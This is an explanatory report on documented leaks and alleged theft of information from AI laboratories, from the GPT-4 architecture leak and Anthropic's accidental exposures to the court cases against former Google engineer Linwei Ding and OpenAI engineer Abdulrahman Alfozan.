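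Judge Edward Davila said in October that he was highly likely to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continued. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that the judge can enforce the promise, and that OpenAI must copy 14 employees' devices for examination. Apple's lawyer said that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples" among the 400. Apple later described the agreement as an order to stop using its information, but OpenAI made the promise voluntarily, and the judge has not ruled that the company stole anything.

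On 30 November Apple asked to update its lawsuit and listed, by its own count, at least 481 trade secrets that it says OpenAI stole. Mekelburg reports in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* that Apple accuses Tan of moving tens of thousands of confidential files and his entire work email account to a personal computer and trying to hide it.

OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. It says an employee who came from Apple and went back after six months sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, then presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple denies getting confidential information this way. OpenAI also accuses Apple of pressing suppliers to identify their OpenAI projects and the workers on them. If true, this would show how much a shared supplier can reveal about a customer. According to *Apple vs OpenAI*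 (2026), neither company has proved its theft claims in court, and the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

Neither xAI nor Apple has accused a foreign government, and a commercial dispute is not evidence that one was involved. Such cases still matter for espionage because files copied to a personal laptop or private email account are outside the company's defences. A foreign intelligence service may find them easier to steal, even if the employee copied them only to do better in the next job.

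### Where the researchers come from

The most quoted figure on foreign researchers comes from MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China's economy. It found that 38 percent of top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37 percent from the United States. Three years earlier, the figures were 27 and 31 percent. *Anthropic前研究員警告*, an article in the American Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, cites these figures in reporting Jacob Coxon's claim that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures have no bearing on whether the claim is true. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible.

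MacroPolo studied people with papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019 and again in 2022. It took each author's workplace from the paper and assigned a country of origin based on where they earned their first degree. It therefore counts a Chinese citizen with a first degree from MIT as American and a naturalized American citizen with one from Beijing as Chinese. The sample includes people at universities and many kinds of company, but it leaves out most people at the leading laboratories who do not publish, including many engineers who keep training runs going.

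The newer figure is four years old, and the leading laboratories do not publish their staff's nationalities. The *Journal* reports only that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, it named 11 researchers it had hired. All of them were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to the *New York Times*. Meta had chosen these people as stars, so their backgrounds are weak evidence about the rest of its staff.

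Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed up on 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample who had been working at American institutions, and found that 87 were still working at one in 2025. Researchers at Toner's centre at Georgetown had earlier found that about 90 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in 2017. Most of these people decided whether to stay before the recent disputes over visas and research security, so today's students may choose differently.

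### Foreign ties and what they predict

A government may be able to pressure someone who has relatives, property or a business in the country it controls. It can delay a passport, investigate a family company or stop a visitor from leaving. Visas create another vulnerability. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has only 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A foreign intelligence service could exploit this by threatening to reveal a past payment that would cost the engineer the job. Fear of losing the visa may also stop an innocent person from reporting an approach.

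These ties do not closely match nationality. An American-born executive with a large investment in the Gulf may have a lot to lose there, while someone who left a country because of its government may be especially unwilling to help that government.

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. The annual rate was about one in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents, roughly six times the rate of one in 13 million for people born in the country, perhaps partly because investigators watched foreign-born residents more closely.

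Both rates are extremely low. AI laboratories attract more interest from foreign intelligence services than ordinary workplaces do. But even if the rate among their foreign-born staff were a thousand times higher, a laboratory with 2,000 foreign-born employees would have about one identified spy a year among them. A manager who suspected the whole group would make the same mistake as one who suspected everyone with debts or a grievance, and could still miss a spy born in the United States.

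Those convicted have come from many backgrounds. Abouammo, who worked for Saudi Arabia, and Mallory, who sold documents to China, are both American citizens. Shannon You, a chemist and naturalized American citizen, was convicted in 2021 of economic espionage over drink-can coatings that she planned to use in a company backed by the Chinese government. Hongjin Tan, a Chinese citizen and permanent resident of the United States, admitted stealing battery secrets from an American oil company, but was charged with theft, not espionage for a state. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing technical information to Russia. He had worked at ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips.

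### Hired away by China and the Gulf

Chinese and Gulf employers also hire openly from American companies. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in 2025, after many years at Google, to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Later that year Tencent, another Chinese technology company, made Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist. Yao had worked at OpenAI on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Abu Dhabi's AI university, which had recruited its president from Carnegie Mellon, opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025, so researchers can work for it without leaving California. No one has shown that any of these moves involved stolen information.

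The limits on what a researcher may take to a new employer are the same whether that employer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Even without trade secrets, a researcher's general skill can be very valuable. Liang Mong-song, a leading engineer at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined its Korean rival Samsung. TSMC accused him of passing on its secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's highest court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. He later became joint head of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and his experience helped it catch up.

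Chinese developers may now depend less on such recruits. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had been at an American institution. The few who return may still have a disproportionate effect, because one person who has run a very large training project can teach a whole team.

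If someone takes secrets abroad, a laboratory's chances in court depend partly on where the new employer does business. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, hired three engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, who brought thousands of confidential documents and source code with them. A Chicago jury awarded Motorola about $765 million in 2020, though judges later reduced the sum. Hytera sold radios in the United States, so American judges could threaten its sales when it was slow to comply. They have much less power over an employer with no customers or property in the country.

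## Documented leaks of training information

Apple and xAI went to court over files that employees allegedly took to a competitor. Most of what outsiders know about how leading models were trained came instead from analysts, journalists, a hacker and a few careless mistakes. The most detailed case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed very little about how it trained GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. The report also states that OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final error from test models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

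Some of what OpenAI withheld was already circulating. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, outlined GPT-4's architecture in January 2023, before the release. In June George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, said publicly that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes a reply from Soumith Chintala, who helped create the AI software PyTorch and worked at Meta. Chintala wrote that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that such information was "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud". The post was light-hearted, but it is unusually direct evidence that gossip about one laboratory's architecture had reached someone at another.

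On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) published a much fuller account in SemiAnalysis, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", whom they did not name. Most of the article was for paying subscribers, but by the next day other people had posted the details on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin.

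The leaked details describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in this design contains several parallel networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can be large without using all its parameters at every step. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which processed each token. Its training reportedly used about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and cost about $63 million. *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, a page on the University of Munich's website, adds that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and that about 280 billion parameters were active at a time.

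The numbers fit together. At six calculations per active parameter for each token, training would take

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 calculations,

and the leaked total is 2.15 × 10^25. The chips would have had to run at about a third of their theoretical speed, which is plausible for so large a run. But this agreement is weak evidence, because anyone who knew the model's size and the number of tokens could have calculated the rest. SemiAnalysis did similar sums for other models in its January article, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*. There it assumed a price of $1.50 for an hour on one A100, at which the GPT-4 run would have cost $81 million to $90 million. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, though he may have included more than the final run.

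Of the leaked claims about GPT-4, the one about its size has the best later support. Jensen Huang told Nvidia's annual conference in March 2024 that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024). Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) notes that Nvidia's presentation also featured a "GPT-MoE" (mixture of experts) of that size, which many people took to be GPT-4. Nvidia made the chips that trained GPT-4, so Huang may have known its size, but he could also have been repeating a figure that had been public for eight months.

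Other details are less certain. Hotz reported that GPT-4 had eight experts, while Patel and Wong reported 16. The list of training data includes RefinedWeb, a dataset that researchers in Abu Dhabi published three months after GPT-4's release. The Decoder describes the other suggested sources, including Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and textbooks, as speculation.

A competitor that trusted the report in July 2023 could have used it to decide whether to train a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Most developers were still training dense models, which use all of them. A dense model of GPT-4's size would take about 6.4 times as much computing to train on the same data, although it would probably also be somewhat better. Google had published work on mixture-of-experts language models years earlier, but the leak revealed that OpenAI had relied on the design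 for its most important product. It also gave competitors a number of experts to start from. Researchers had found lower error with 64 to 128 experts, but OpenAI reportedly chose 16 because larger numbers are harder to train reliably.

The competitor could also have budgeted 25,000 chips for about three months to train the model and clusters of 128 chips to run it for customers. It would still have needed to write the code, collect the data and work out the post-training, which the leak barely covered.

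Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was hiding the architecture because others could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. Google and Anthropic had comparable models by March 2024, but nobody has shown that the leak helped either company. DeepSeek's V2 model of May 2024 had more than 160 experts and used six at a time, and SemiAnalysis concluded that its developers "did not copy what Western firms did." The developers may still have found it useful to know that a mixture of experts had worked at GPT-4's scale.

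No public evidence connects a state to the leak, and after July 2023 intelligence services could learn these details without a spy. OpenAI has not become more transparent since. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the documentation of OpenAI's later models as a fragmented mixture of launch posts, model pages and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks).

### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

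In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April, but the public did not learn of the breach until July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it, citing two anonymous sources. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints the article.

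The executives did not announce the theft because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to the country's security, since they thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to another state. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it has not published its evidence, and law enforcement had no chance to check it at the time. A private individual can also sell stolen material to a state. In 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking for China's intelligence and police agencies. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into computers on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it found. Nothing suggests that anyone did this with material from OpenAI's forum.

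The contents of the stolen discussions have never become public, so outsiders cannot judge how valuable they were. Engineers in such a forum may explain why they chose a method and what went wrong with the alternatives. The timing also made the discussions more valuable, because OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training run in August 2022 and was preparing to release the model.

The breach alarmed some employees. Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. But Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the *Times* in June 2024 that theft of her company's latest designs would "probably not" do great harm to society, though it might help a bad actor later. She was talking about danger to the public, and the same designs could still have been very useful to a competitor.

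### Reasoning models before o1

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reporters had been writing about the project behind it for ten months.

The first account came in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman. Two people told Reuters that researchers had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery. One said that a project called Q* had produced a model that could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren when given vast computing resources. Reuters could not verify these abilities (*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, 2023). Another source told The Verge that the board had never received the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023). Altman later called the Q* story an "unfortunate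 leak", which The Decoder took as indirect confirmation that the project existed.

Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (July 2024), based on an internal document and people familiar with the work, reports that Q* was now called Strawberry and involved a specialised form of post-training. One source compared it to STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method Stanford researchers had published in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The developers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, train the model on it and repeat the process.

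The document described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do but did not explain how it worked, which one source said was a closely guarded secret even inside the company. OpenAI was training models on a "deep-research" dataset and wanted them to browse the web on their own with a "computer-using agent". Four people who had heard OpenAI's pitches said it had been hinting at the advance to outside developers. In August, other press reports said that Strawberry did better when it had more time to think, and that OpenAI was using it to write training data for its next large model.

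Much of this turned out to be accurate. When OpenAI released o1, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that more thinking time improved the answers. In early 2025 it launched Deep Research and products built on a "Computer-Using Agent". The comparison with STaR is harder to check because OpenAI has not published its training method in enough detail.

Before o1's release, a rival could have learned from these articles that training a model on its own reasoning seemed to work, and which public paper to start from. The STaR comparison appeared two months before o1. If efficiency triples each year, a two-month head start is equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much computing power. The actual benefit was probably smaller, since a rival would have needed time to confirm the rumour.

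DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and published its training method in January 2025. By then it could also learn from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included performance charts and examples of the model's reasoning, so the effect of the earlier leaks cannot be isolated. DeepSeek may have needed little help from either the leaks or the announcement. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at Hugging Face, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that reinforcement learning alone can evidently produce very strong results.

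Nobody has publicly identified the people who talked to Reuters. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking, but Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what they had leaked. No public evidence connects the two researchers to the Reuters stories.

### Anthropic's accidental exposures

Anthropic made two mistakes within a week in March 2026 that publicly exposed internal material. The first involved the system that stores files for its website, where uploads were public unless someone marked them as private, and outsiders could request them without logging in. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reports that close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible. Many were unused images and logos, but they also included draft announcements.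 Anthropic fixed the problem after the magazine *Fortune* told the company about it, and blamed human error.

The most important file was a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. Another version differed only in calling the model Capybara. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the model in the draft as fully trained, expensive to run and part of a new tier above Opus, until then its largest tier. Anthropic then confirmed to *Fortune* that it was testing a model with much better reasoning, coding and cybersecurity skills.

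Rivals could learn from the draft roughly how far Anthropic had got and what kind of product to expect, but not how to build one. The information was also useful only briefly, since Anthropic had written the draft for publication.

Five days later Anthropic accidentally included a source map in an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant. Developers usually ship a compressed version of their code that is hard for people to read, but the source map allowed anyone to recover the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X. Within hours people had copied the code to several public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

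The leak of Claude Code's source code covered about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. It did not include model weights, customer data or passwords. The code was for the harness, the software around the model that tells it how to use other programs and restricts what it may do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, explains that at least some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so competitors could study it to improve their own products. The code is valuable engineering knowledge but, strictly speaking, not training information.

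The code contained clues about the next model. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, found further signs of Capybara and inferred that it could handle more text at once and might come in a fast and a slow version. He also suspected that someone had bypassed Anthropic's normal release checks, but Anthropic denied this. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

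No foreign state is known to have been involved in either exposure, but foreign intelligence services had the same access to the exposed material as everyone else. Anthropic has not said who viewed the website files before *Fortune* did. Nolan points out that AI coding tools now make it much easier to search for such files automatically.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese laboratories

In May 2023, CNBC reported from internal documents that Google's new model, PaLM 2, had 340 billion parameters and had been trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google had said only that PaLM 2 was smaller than its predecessor but used more computing, and the leaked figures fit both statements. The same month, SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. The memo gave the engineer's opinions about strategy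 and contained no training recipe. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later confirmed that it was authentic, according to LongPort (2023).

Court cases can also make training information public. In early 2025 a judge unsealed internal Meta messages in a lawsuit brought by authors. The messages showed that staff had discussed training on LibGen, a huge collection of pirated books, and that one manager had considered it essential for matching the best models. A competitor could learn which data Meta thought was worth a serious legal risk. This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from Meta's own correspondence.

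In June 2025 *Business Insider* found that Scale AI, a data supplier to Google, Meta and xAI, had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The documents included instructions for work on all three companies' models, some of them marked confidential. The GPT-4 leak did not include this kind of post-training material.

Chinese developers have leaks too. In an anonymous online post in July 2025, someone claiming to work on Huawei's Pangu models accused the team of passing off competitors' models as its own. Huawei had just denied a similar accusation from an outside group. The identity of the post's author remains unconfirmed. English-language reporters probably miss many such posts. Companies like DeepSeek may also have fewer methods to leak because they publish much of their research.

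Recent leaks about the leading American laboratories have mostly concerned what their models can do. The Decoder's article on Mythos also reported that OpenAI had finished the main training run of a model code-named Spud. In November 2026, more than two dozen people spoke to Mills (2026) about the widening gap between the power of AI models and human control over them, for the article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. These people seem closer to whistleblowers than to traders of secrets, but foreign governments can also learn from such articles that Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models than the ones they sell.

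### Why spies are missing from the list

| Case | Type of information | Route | Confirmation | Known state link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of technology | Intrusion | Two anonymous sources | None; OpenAI blamed a private individual |
| PaLM 2, 2023 | Size and amount of data | Internal documents seen by CNBC | Fits Google's own statements | None |
| Google memo, 2023 | Strategy | Leaked document | Hassabis confirmed it | None |
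| GPT-4, 2023 | Architecture, size, data, cost | Unnamed sources to analysts | Partial support from Nvidia | None |
| Q* and Strawberry, 2023–24 | Type of method, goals | Sources and a document seen by Reuters | Later products matched much of it | None |
| Meta's book data, 2025 | Data sources | Court case | Meta's own messages | None |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Post-training instructions | Publicly accessible files | *Business Insider* read them | None |
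| Huawei Pangu, 2025 | Alleged copying of models | Anonymous post | None; Huawei denied a similar claim | None |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Progress and product plans | Publicly accessible files | Anthropic confirmed the model | None |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code of the harness | Packaging mistake | Anthropic confirmed it | None |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | Abilities and safety concerns | Employees to Axios | More than two dozen sources | None |

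The last column is a poor guide to how much states have obtained. Journalists usually publish the leaks they receive, but intelligence services keep theirs secret to protect their sources and to stop the laboratory from changing its plans, so their successes seldom become public. *Fortune* told Anthropic about the accidentally exposed files, but an intelligence service that found them first would probably have copied them and said nothing.

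If intelligence services had obtained 34 secrets from AI laboratories, and each theft had a 2 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none would be publicly known would be 0.98^34, or about 50 percent. The table could therefore look the same whether foreign services had obtained dozens of secrets or none.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. The theft from OpenAI's forum is on the list only because two people told a newspaper about it more than a year later. Prosecutors can make other losses public, as they did with the files Linwei Ding took from Google and the recordings they attribute to Abdulrahman Alfozan.

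## Two insiders in court: Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan

Prosecutors have brought cases against two engineers from leading AI companies, and the court papers describe what they allegedly did in more detail than is available for almost any leak. Linwei Ding copied files about Google's data centres while he was looking for investors in China. Abdulrahman Alfozan is accused of planting a recorder in a conference room at OpenAI and has not yet stood trial. Officials presented both cases as threats to national security, but neither man currently stands convicted of helping a foreign government. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge overturned that part of the verdict in August.

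### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on software that helped graphics chips (GPUs) run AI jobs efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the hardware and the programs that manage it.

Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories. Several concerned tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Others covered its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The secrets included no model weights, data mixtures or training recipes, so a rival could have used them to build a better computer for training models but would still have had to work out how to train them. A better computer can still shorten training considerably. A run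 that takes 100 days on a cluster operating at 30 percent of its theoretical speed takes 75 days at 40 percent.

Ding uploaded the first 129 files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. He had uploaded nearly 600 by the end of July and continued until 2 May 2023. At trial, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages. They claimed 105 of the documents, about one in 12, as trade secrets. The figure of 500 files, which still appears in news reports, dates from the first charges in 2024.

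### Two companies in China

Ding's case began as an ordinary job search. According to trial evidence reported by The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, he started talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success. One company thought he had too little experience with GPUs, and another worried that Google's in-house systems were so unusual that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere.

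In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu. Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer in June, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. In August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that once a person had left the job, it applied to the documents but not to knowledge. He was only partly right, because trade secret law also covers specific secrets that a person has memorised.

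Ding was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf while still working for Google. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to make software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He never told Google about either company.

MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, accepted Zhisuan into its autumn programme. Prosecutors alleged that Ding got in partly by passing off Google's technology as his own in a demonstration video. They also said he listed a Google vice president as a referee, with an email address that Ding controlled. On 24 November 2023 he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. He claimed in his slides that fewer than ten people in the world could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, that he was one of them, and that he would "replicate and upgrade"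 Google's platform. He seems to have offered investors his own experience at least as much as anything in the files.

### How Google found out

Google missed its first chance to catch Ding in December 2023. On 2 December, while in China, he uploaded 66 more files to another personal account, and the company's security staff noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had destroyed any confidential files. Fuller closed the case without knowing about the 14,000 pages in the first account. Later that month Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer.

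Google's office records also falsely showed Ding at work while he was abroad, because an intern was scanning his badge at the entrance. She testified that colleagues often did this for each other after Google began requiring staff to return to the office.

Ding resigned on 26 December. A few days later an outsider, still unidentified, told Google about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour, searched his earlier activity and found the old uploads. It referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his house on 6 January, and he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

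About 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google had logged the uploads throughout, but its software registers about six million file transfers a day. If it flagged only one in 100,000, analysts would have 60 alerts to investigate every day. A member of Google's security team said Ding's way of copying also removed details that the software used to recognise confidential material. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of insider threats "horrific".

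### The trial

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they increased the charges to 14 counts, with one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. After an 11-day trial in San Francisco, the jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted him on all counts.

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect them. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Prosecutors said that only staff who needed the actual trade secrets for their work could see them. The jury accepted that Google had done enough to satisfy the law, but the legal standard is low for a company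 worried about spies. If 160,000 people can read a document and each has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 80 percent.

The defence also stressed that Ding had never used, sold or passed on the files. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had sent them to anyone, and they showed no evidence that he had. Nobody has shown that any Chinese company or agency received the material.

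The two sides disagreed about how useful the files could have been to Zhisuan. Prosecutors said the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. His view fits what Collins and MacKenzie found about lasers and nuclear weapons, although Ding had worked on the real system and would have understood the documents better than a stranger. Much of the material may also have been of little direct use to him, because Rongshu had planned to buy Nvidia chips and a detailed description of Google's own chip does not help anyone operate Nvidia's. The files on GPU systems and on managing large clusters would probably have been more useful.

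### Why the espionage convictions fell

The espionage charges depended on whether Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state. Prosecutors did not have to show that any government was involved. Judge Vince Chhabria had settled this before the trial, when Ding tried to have the charges dismissed, arguing that no state had sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

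The evidence of Ding's intentions came mostly from the autumn and winter of 2023. He had discussed an investment of 10 million yuan with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai. His presentation in Beijing listed Lingang, a state-owned supercomputer company and a research institute under a government ministry as potential customers. Another presentation quoted national policies encouraging AI development. In December, a Zhisuan memo described plans to serve government agencies and universities. Ding also applied that month to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. After the verdict, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described this as evidence that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

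The dates were a problem because Ding had copied the trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, months before any of this, and a crime of intent requires intent at the time of the act. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria said at a June 2026 hearing that he could hardly infer what Ding had intended in April from what Ding did in September or October.

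Prosecutors argued to Chhabria that a jury could reasonably believe Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state from the beginning. They also argued that the same crime included his download to a personal computer in December 2023, when he already had those contacts. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences. The espionage case might therefore have ended differently if prosecutors had built it around the download.

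Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, as Reuters reports in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the claim that he was trying to help a foreign government. Someone directed by an intelligence officer would probably have been more methodical, though an amateur may also hope to please a government.

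Some observers had doubted the connection from the start. In GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in 2024 that the files sounded more like trade secrets than national security secrets. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. He later rejected the defence's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

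### Ding's sentence and appeal

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to Soha's Vietnamese report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement. Chhabria thought the usual range of zero to six months was too lenient. He had ruled 12 days earlier that the theft was disorganised, but now called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

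Ding also has to pay Google nearly $190,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts his fine at $2,500, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives $25,000. His sentence being one day short of a year may matter more to him than the fine. Under American immigration law, a theft sentence of a full year can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid, even for a permanent resident like Ding.

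Ding is appealing the theft convictions. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers had already told the court that his company Zhisuan no longer operated.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Reuters (2026) reports that the FBI believes he installed it about two days earlier.

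AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports the rest of the FBI's initial account. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to use, nearly a dozen times in September. He had also asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which recorded him entering and checking where the device had been. Staff then found a similar device in an unattended bag that also contained his wallet and identification.

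FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with a single offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They don't have to prove that the conversations were secret or valuable, or that he meant to give them to anyone. The FBI does not explain in its complaint what he wanted the recordings for. Attorney General Todd Blanche went further in public, describing an attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications and calling such theft a serious threat to national security.

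The first court dispute was over bail. Alfozan, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers said that immigration rules required his wife to leave by that date and that he was about to start parental leave. Prosecutors said his phone showed frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond, which Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared to "a complete blank check". On 19 October, Tse ordered him to stay in jail, Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

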